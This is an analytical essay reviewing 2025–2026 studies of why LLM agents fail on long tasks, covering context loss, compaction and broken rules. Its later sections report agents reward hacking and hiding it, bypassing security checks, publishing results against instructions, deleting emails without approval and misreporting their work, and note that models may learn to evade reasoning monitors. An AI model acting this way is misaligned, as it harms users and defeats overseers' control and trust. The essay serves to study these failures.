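Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on increasingly long versions of tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length in every area, although the models' scores began to fall at different points. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest, and Claude's fell from 96% to 4%.

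However, the robot result is poor evidence that agents lose track of context. The model wrote its whole plan in one response before the arms moved, so it had no long history to track. Its failures were mostly in planning, which still counts as execution under the separating test.

Across more than 3,100 failed runs, Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to "process-level" risks and 27.5% to "design-level" ones. The process-level group includes agents that misread their instructions, so the 72.5% is not the share of execution errors. The design-level group includes both limited memory and forgotten constraints, and false assumptions about what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but the percentages they chart are split by area, not by task length.

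### When losing context causes a misunderstanding

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, report one of the steepest declines. They split each web task into two related requests. After the agent completed the first, they filled its context with up to 150,000 tokens of records from unrelated tasks, then made the second request. This request omitted a detail that the agent could recover only from the first, as in "buy that movie we saved earlier".

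Without the unrelated records, success rates were 40–50%. With 150,000 tokens of context, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. The reasoning model o4-mini dropped less, from 46.2% to 21.2%. Chung and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 and Llama 4. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results can't show how a 2026 model would do.

In about 65% of its failures, the reasoning model o4-mini got stuck repeating itself until it reached the step limit, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for Claude 3.7. So reasoning agents can still get stuck in loops on real websites, even though reasoning made the Qwen3 models more resistant to earlier errors on the adding task.

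Not all of these failures count against the forecast. In roughly half to three-quarters of failed runs, depending on the model, the agent never returned to the website it needed. It often continued with the most recent unrelated task instead. For example, an agent that should have been looking for a map of a Six Flags park might keep searching for restaurants on Yelp. By the separating test, losing track of the first request led to something closer to a misunderstanding of the second, because even a perfect search for restaurants would not have given the user a map.

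The remaining failures are clearer execution errors. In 37% of o4-mini's runs, the agent returned to the right website but still failed, either by reaching the step limit or by stopping too soon. But losing context can cause both misunderstandings and execution errors, so an agent with a better memory would have fewer of both. That makes it less certain that misunderstandings would become a larger share of failures.

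### Do human-written plans prevent failure?

If planning or comprehension were the main obstacle, giving an agent a good plan should prevent most failures. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested this on 104 live-website tasks in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* Experts had already marked the essential stages of each task. The researchers used a language model to turn these stages into short plans, corrected the plans by hand, and gave them to agents to carry out.

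GPT-5-nano succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks with these plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. In 10.4% of its failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

This is strong evidence of weak execution, but memory problems probably caused few of the failures. The plans averaged three stages, and the agents took about seven actions per task. A success rate of 36.4% over seven actions implies that roughly 13% of actions contained an error that made the task fail, which is far too many to blame on a long history. All three are small models from 2025, chosen partly for their low cost, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest agents. GPT-5-nano also judged whether each run had succeeded, though the researchers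 checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

Some of the failures might not be execution errors either. When agents got stuck, they often turned to a web search, and 16.7% of GPT-5-nano's actions were outside the website the task required. Without reading the individual runs, we can't tell whether the agent had forgotten which site to use or thought another site would work.

### Losing details in compaction

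Compaction keeps the context short, but the summaries cause errors of their own. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent trying to name a mushroom from several clues. The agent had verified four facts when the harness, which summarized the run at fixed intervals, produced a summary that left them out. The agent then guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of the correct "Medusa mushroom". A person who lost their notes at that point would have had the same trouble.

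They measured how often this happens with a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. Across 12 rounds of summarizing, a wrong answer became right 1,486 times and a right answer became wrong 1,009 times. Summarizing helped on balance, but 40% of the changes were for the worse. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was already correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. A real harness couldn't do this, since it has no access to the correct answers, but the difference gives an idea of how much badly timed summaries lower accuracy.

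When an agent loses a fact, the result is usually an execution error, because the agent still knows what the user wants. The loss of an instruction is harder to classify, as with the forgotten bag in the flight example. A summary can drop either one, and a harness that keeps the user's original message word for word would prevent only the loss of instructions.

### Can better harnesses solve the problem?

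One could reply to this evidence that losing track of context is a flaw in the harness, and that developers will fix it without better models. Several recent experiments support part of that reply.

Li and colleagues' method, SelfCompact, lets the model decide when to summarize. At regular intervals, the harness shows the model a short checklist. The model summarizes if it has just settled part of the problem and continues if it is stuck or in the middle of a line of reasoning. Across three sets of search tasks, this raised MiniMax-M2.5's average accuracy from 54.6% to 63.9%, compared with 59.3% for summaries at a fixed threshold. Two other open models gained about 10 points over having no summaries. When GLM-4.7-Flash chose when to summarize without the checklist, its accuracy fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed threshold.

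Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of managing context, and the table shows the one with the best overall average for each of two models. Qwen3.5 did best when it could hand parts of the search to sub-agents that reported back only a summary, and GLM-4.7 did best with summaries triggered by length. The last column is the share of runs left after subtracting the paper's other three outcomes.

| Model and benchmark | Context management | Correct | Gave up or unsure | No answer | Confident but wrong |
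|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp | None | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp | Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | None | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | Summaries | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5, xbench-DeepSearch | None | 56.2% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5, xbench-DeepSearch | Sub-agents | 62.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 26.4% |
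| GLM-4.7, xbench-DeepSearch | None | 56.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| GLM-4.7, xbench-DeepSearch | Summaries | 57.8% | 1.6% | 18.2% | 22.4% |

On BrowseComp, context management almost stopped the agents from giving up, but many runs then reached a limit before producing an answer, so one kind of execution failure largely replaced another. GLM-4.7's rate of giving up or being unsure fell by 57 points, while its accuracy rose by only 15. An increase in runs that reached a limit without an answer accounted for most of the difference. A limit higher than 100 turns might have let some of these runs succeed.

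Agents also did more work with context management. Qwen3.5 made 57 tool calls per BrowseComp question with sub-agents, compared with 22 without any context management. Xia and colleagues therefore see context management largely as a way to get an agent to spend more effort on a question. When the agent was run several times, discarding the runs in which it gave up or was unsure raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points on average over choosing among all the runs.

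The largest gains come from *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the original record of everything the agent has seen instead of summarizing it. The agent keeps short notes on what it has done and what remains, and a small separate model selects the parts of the record that the next action is likely to need. In one example, an agent looks up its coworkers' account details at step 9 but has to top up a balance before it can pay them. It gets the same details back at step 33, when it makes the payments.

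They tested this on 168 everyday app tasks (AppWorld), office work and telephone-company support with Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Average success rose from 62.4% with the full history to 75.7%. The choice of method made a large difference on AppWorld.

| What the agent sees | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.5% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
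| Retrieval | 11.9% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| LLMLingua-2 (text compression) | 21.4% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| SWE-Pruner (selective pruning) | 79.2% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| CarryOn | 79.8% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

A harness cut Claude's failures from 56.5% of tasks to 20.2% with no change to the model. This is the clearest evidence here that context problems still caused many failures in a 2026 model from a leading developer, and that a harness could prevent most of them. But Claude oddly did much worse than two small open models when all three had the full history, so part of its gain may reflect a problem specific to that setup. Poor context management was also worse than none, since retrieval cut Claude's success rate to 11.9%.

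The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the model that selects evidence was trained on successful runs from the training portions of the same benchmarks. Even on these benchmarks, Qwen did no better on office tasks with CarryOn than with its full history (66.3% in both cases), and Claude did better on telephone support with plain text compression (80.0%) than with CarryOn (75.0%).

### A large share of failures, or only a persistent one?

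Execution errors still cause a large share of some 2026 models' failures on long searches. On BrowseComp without context management, giving up or being unsure accounted for 82% of Qwen3.5's failures and 88% of GLM-4.7's. The rest were confident wrong answers, which an agent that misread the question would be more likely to give.

However, these shares don't carry over to ordinary work, because these research questions, like METR's tasks, leave little for the agent to misunderstand. The adding task is the most extreme case, since every failure on it is an execution error by design. Such tests can show that execution errors persist, but not what share of failures those errors would cause when users give vague instructions.

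The harness experiments give a rough estimate of how many failures come from handling context badly. If the model and tasks stay the same, failures that disappear with better context management probably had something to do with context. Average failures fell by about 35% with *CarryOn*, by 15–20% with SelfCompact, and by 18–23% with the best methods that Xia and colleagues tested. These figures could be too low because every method still loses some details. They could also be too high because some agents also made more searches.

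Better harnesses would increase misunderstanding's share of failures, as the forecast predicts, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5 of every 100 tasks, and better context management reduces its total failures from 37.6 to 24.3, as in the CarryOn average. If all the prevented failures are execution errors, misunderstanding's share rises from 13% to 21%. For misunderstanding to cause most failures, the agent would also have to avoid about three-quarters of the roughly 19 other failures that remain.

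The results on xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search questions, show how uncertain this shift is. Better context management raised the share of Qwen3.5's failures that were confident wrong answers from 53% to 69%, as the forecast predicts. For GLM-4.7 the share fell from 61% to 53%, because so many of its runs now ended without an answer. Even the rise for Qwen3.5 may have little to do with misunderstanding, since an agent can also be confidently wrong when it reads the clues correctly but believes a false claim on a web page.

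## When an agent breaks a stated rule, did it misunderstand the rule?

The forecast counts broken constraints as misunderstandings. That is correct when the agent misread the constraint, as with the flight agent's £300 limit, but not when it disregarded the constraint. If the agent lost track of the constraint, the failure could count either way. The forbidden action may look the same in all three cases, but the cause matters because clearer instructions and better comprehension would prevent only the misreadings.

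### Four checks for the cause of a breach

One way to find the cause is to stop the run just before the breach and ask the agent to state the rule. This works best on a copy of the run, because the question reminds the agent of the rule. The experimenter should also ask whether the planned action would break the rule, since the flight agent could have quoted the £300 limit word for word and still have misread it. The table shows the results we would expect from this check and three others.

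| Check | Misread rule | Lost rule | Disregarded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to state the rule and apply it to its plan | Says the plan is allowed | Can't state the rule | Says the plan breaks the rule |
| Present the rule alone | Misapplies it again | Applies it correctly | Applies it correctly, at least when breaking it brings no benefit |
| Repeat the rule late in the run | Still breaks it | Follows it | Often still breaks it |
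| Read the reasoning before the breach | Contains a wrong version of the rule | Doesn't mention the rule | Mentions the rule and goes ahead |

An agent can also break a rule that it knows and is trying to follow. For example, it might state a word limit correctly but exceed it because it miscounted its words, which is an execution error.

### Agents that can state the rule they broke

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, used the first check on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each conversation, the user set a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked follow-up questions that didn't repeat it. Later in each conversation, Zhu and Yuan split it into two copies, making the next request in one and asking the model to restate the rule in the other.

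The models failed in 79 of 875 responses, and in 70 of those cases (88.6%) they could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. The other models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures (84.4%).

So the model still remembered most of these rules, and a rule about three bullet points is hard to misread. But the definition of a disregarded constraint used so far is too broad here, because it requires only that the agent can state the rule it breaks. Most of these failures would meet it, though nothing shows that the model considered the rule when it answered. In a follow-up test, models recalled every numerical rule after 50 turns but obeyed only 79% of the time, and all five breaches involved counting within the response. Zhu and Yuan also counted a response as a failure if it missed either the rule or the user's request, so some of the 79 failures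 may not have broken a rule.

Going by the recovery rates reported for each model, reinstating the rule fully corrected 49 of the 79 failures, even though the models could already recall the rule. *Remember When It Matters* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, describes a failure that would explain this, in which information the agent still has stops influencing its next decision. An agent that breaks a rule this way has not quite lost the rule, but it is not knowingly disregarding it either.

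### Airline rules in isolation and in use

The conversations in that study involved no tools. *Aegis* uses the second check to make a similar comparison for agents that do use tools. It examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 in five kinds of work. In the airline tasks, breaking policy rules caused 21% of GPT-4.1's failures, 42% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 50% of o3's. The agents most often broke the rule that determined which bookings a customer could change, based on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership.

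The models applied these rules correctly in isolation but made errors when the context also held tool results, other instructions and irrelevant information. This is evidence against misunderstanding, because a model that had misunderstood a rule should have misapplied it in isolation too.

The agents also erred in both directions, sometimes making forbidden changes and sometimes telling customers that a permitted upgrade was impossible. An agent that didn't care about the rules would have little reason to refuse an eligible upgrade. The agents most likely understood the rule but worked out its consequences incorrectly, which is an execution error.

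The evidence is limited, however. The 142 failures are spread over three models and five kinds of work, an average of fewer than ten per combination, so o3's 50% may represent only a handful of runs. Presenting a rule alone also shows the model which rule matters, as well as removing clutter. In a real conversation the agent has to notice that for itself, and an agent that never realises a rule applies has arguably misunderstood the task. *Aegis* also tried having the tools check the rules and report which bookings the customer could change. On the tasks used for the analysis, GPT-4.1 had three rule failures both before and after this change. If distraction were the whole problem, we would expect some improvement, although three cases are too few to show much.

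*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tested the effect of clutter more directly by adding irrelevant material, such as sponsored results, to what the tools returned. This lowered strong models' performance by 27.3% on average. In one example, a user wanted a meal that took 20 minutes, and the agent recommended a sponsored recipe that took 46. This looks more like careless filtering than a misreading, because the user had stated the limit plainly.

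### Do rules weaken as a run gets longer?

An agent that misreads a rule should break it the first time the rule matters. If an agent follows a rule for a long time and then breaks it, the agent probably understood the rule to begin with.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern when no one was trying to trick the agent. Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B increasingly broke a ban on bullet points as their context grew, but they almost always followed an instruction to begin each reply with "STATUS:", whatever the context length. Gemma 4 31B followed the ban throughout, so the decline isn't inevitable.

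Within a single response, the pattern reverses. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models obeyed bans on commas or particular words nearly 100% of the time, but often forgot instructions about how to end the response, such as with a set phrase. DeepSeek's compliance with such instructions fell by 50% when it also had a task to solve.

The results may differ because following some rules leaves reminders in the context. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" adds another example of the rule, while a reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned. An instruction about the last line of a response also leaves no trace until the agent reaches that line. Whatever the reason for the difference, these formatting rules are too simple for misreading to explain why compliance fell.

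### An instruction lost in compaction

In February 2026, an AI alignment director at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent, an open-source personal assistant, had deleted emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions.

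| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the rule (37%). The agent had obeyed the rule while it was in view, so most of these breaches are cases of a lost constraint.

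But the agent also deleted emails in 13 sessions where it had just seen the rule again, and losing the rule can't explain those deletions. It may have taken a message like "continue" as permission, which would be a misunderstanding. The sessions weren't fully independent, because Wang and colleagues combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message.

In a broader test of standing instructions, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini's rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the type of conversation. When a small separate model kept a list of the user's rules and attached it to the summary, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Compliance meant choosing the correct answer from two options, so 54% is close to guessing.

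*The Missing Boundary* (2026) found an even larger contrast. Agents overstepped their limits in 87% of cases when the summary left out the constraints and in none when it kept them. One summary kept the goal of restoring a service and the means to do it, but left out the requirement to wait for approval. Adding that requirement back prevented the breach.

These experiments show what happens once a rule is gone, but not how many breaches happen that way in practice. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) looked at 269 constraints in SWE-chat, a set of coding sessions. Among the constraints that came up again after compaction, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

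Something other than a missing instruction caused most of the 33 breaches in these sessions, since 26 involved rules that were still in the summary. If agents had broken the dropped rules at the same 19% rate as the rules still in the summary, four or five of the other seven breaches would have happened anyway, so compaction may account for only two or three of the 33. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction. However, a rule can still lose its influence after compaction even if it remains in the summary.

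### Rules that agents knowingly break

The best evidence that agents sometimes break rules they understand comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking here means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system or the task's setup instead of doing the task. After OpenAI's o3 produced such a plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably said its cheating was acceptable, so it wasn't simply answering "no" to every such question.

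METR also added instructions to one task's prompt, such as telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. METR counted only plans in the model's first response, before it could have lost the instruction over a long run. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR thinks the model could probably tell the scenario was artificial.

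Even careful reviewers can't always tell why a model broke a rule. In another task, METR allowed models to use only a small set of programming operations, but they often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its main findings because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned to ignore the restriction or had forgotten it.

An agent's ability to act can also change its behavior. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open models in a simulated bank whose policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting payments to avoid the limit. When Llama 3.1 could only write text, it never suggested breaking the policy. Given the same prompts and a transfer tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of ordinary cases and 85% of cases that described the payment as an internal adjustment.

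Llama could evidently apply the policy, so misreading is a poor explanation for its violations. But nobody asked about its plans at the time, so we can't tell whether it knowingly broke the policy or the policy stopped influencing it once it had a tool to use. Mistral 7B did break the policy in text, in up to 18% of cases of one type, and Yu and colleagues think most of those responses came from misreading it. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the second check, since an agent may apply a rule correctly in isolation because it has nothing to gain by breaking it.

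### Cheating by more recent models

METR's (2026) estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, mentioned earlier, vary widely because METR treated cheating in the same runs in three different ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

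METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measure of what the model can do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which implies that the model tried to cheat in every run of them. Under METR's usual scoring, every failure on those tasks would therefore be a cheating attempt. Calling these failures execution errors or misunderstandings would hide why they happened.

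Some of this cheating broke no stated rule, because METR's definition also covers exploiting a bug that the instructions never mentioned. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so misunderstanding could explain some of the cheating. But it also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior, which is more consistent with knowing that the behavior was unwanted.

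*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI suggests may reflect genuine misunderstanding. This is the strongest evidence here that some cheating comes from misunderstanding, but a model that knew the rule could give the same answer to excuse itself.

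### How much does the reasoning reveal?

The reasoning an agent writes before acting may help settle such cases. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead, which is good evidence that they disregarded the constraint. But models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for these actions. So an agent that doesn't mention cheating in its reasoning may still have had the rule in mind.

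METR had more success with o3. OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 earlier requests and shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. The flagged reasoning closely matched the plans o3 had described openly. However, the detector can't find cases where the agent cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning.

METR warns that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't notice. Reasoning that never mentions breaking a rule would then be weak evidence that the agent misunderstood the rule.

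### Persistence and staying within scope

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behavior similar to cheating on a test, but in ordinary work, during internal use of a model designed to work for long periods. In one incident, the user told the model to post results only to an internal channel, but it got around restrictions and published them on a public website. In another, it bypassed a security check and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so.

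The second incident is a clear case of disregard. The first is less clear because the benchmark's instructions said to submit results publicly, so the model had two conflicting instructions and may have misjudged which took priority. That would be a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't explain why the model treated the restrictions as an obstacle to get around.

Earlier models had given up on publishing the results when they met the same restrictions. The persistence that helps an agent finish hard tasks also led this one to violate those restrictions.

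Some of these failures may still happen because the agent forgot the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training a model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer, which wouldn't have happened if it had already remembered every rule and ignored it.

The company's next planned release showed a similar conflict between persistence and limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after internal tests in which it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Neither report covers how often the model exceeded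 its authority or whether it understood the limits, so some of these cases could be misunderstandings about scope.

It is unclear whether agents disregard rules more often as they become more capable. AISI found no clear trend across the models it tested, and thinks the differences between them depend heavily on how developers trained them. The US standards agency NIST cites research by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. That result may not apply to tasks a model can complete, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible one.

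### If the agent neither misunderstood nor slipped

The forecast's first premise leaves out a third cause of failure, disregarded constraints. When misunderstandings and execution errors are nearly equal, even a few failures of this third kind could mean that misunderstanding no longer causes most failures. In the earlier example, with 50 misunderstandings and 46 execution errors per 1,000 tasks, four more failures from disregarded rules would reduce misunderstanding's share to exactly half.

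An early version of o3 cheated in about 7 of every 1,000 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, one of METR's sets of software tasks. HCAST isn't typical of ordinary work, but the comparison shows that disregard for rules doesn't have to be common to change which cause accounts for most failures. Some of the 50 failures counted as misunderstandings may also belong elsewhere. If 15 of them were really disregarded rules, misunderstanding's share would fall from 52% to 36%.

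One could object that cases where an agent disregards a rule still support the forecast, because the agent is pursuing the wrong goal from the user's point of view. METR suggests this could happen because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating that nobody catches. An agent trained this way may learn to aim for the score instead of what the user asked for, even though it can describe the request accurately.

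On that view, the forecast would be right that a growing share of failures comes from what agents aim for rather than how well they carry it out. But the agent wouldn't have misunderstood anything, so a clearer prompt or an answer to a clarifying question would give it no new information.

Agents also probably don't learn one wrong goal and pursue it everywhere. METR found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring program on the RE-Bench tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder. Counting disregarded rules on tests with visible scoring would therefore probably overstate how often agents break rules in ordinary work.
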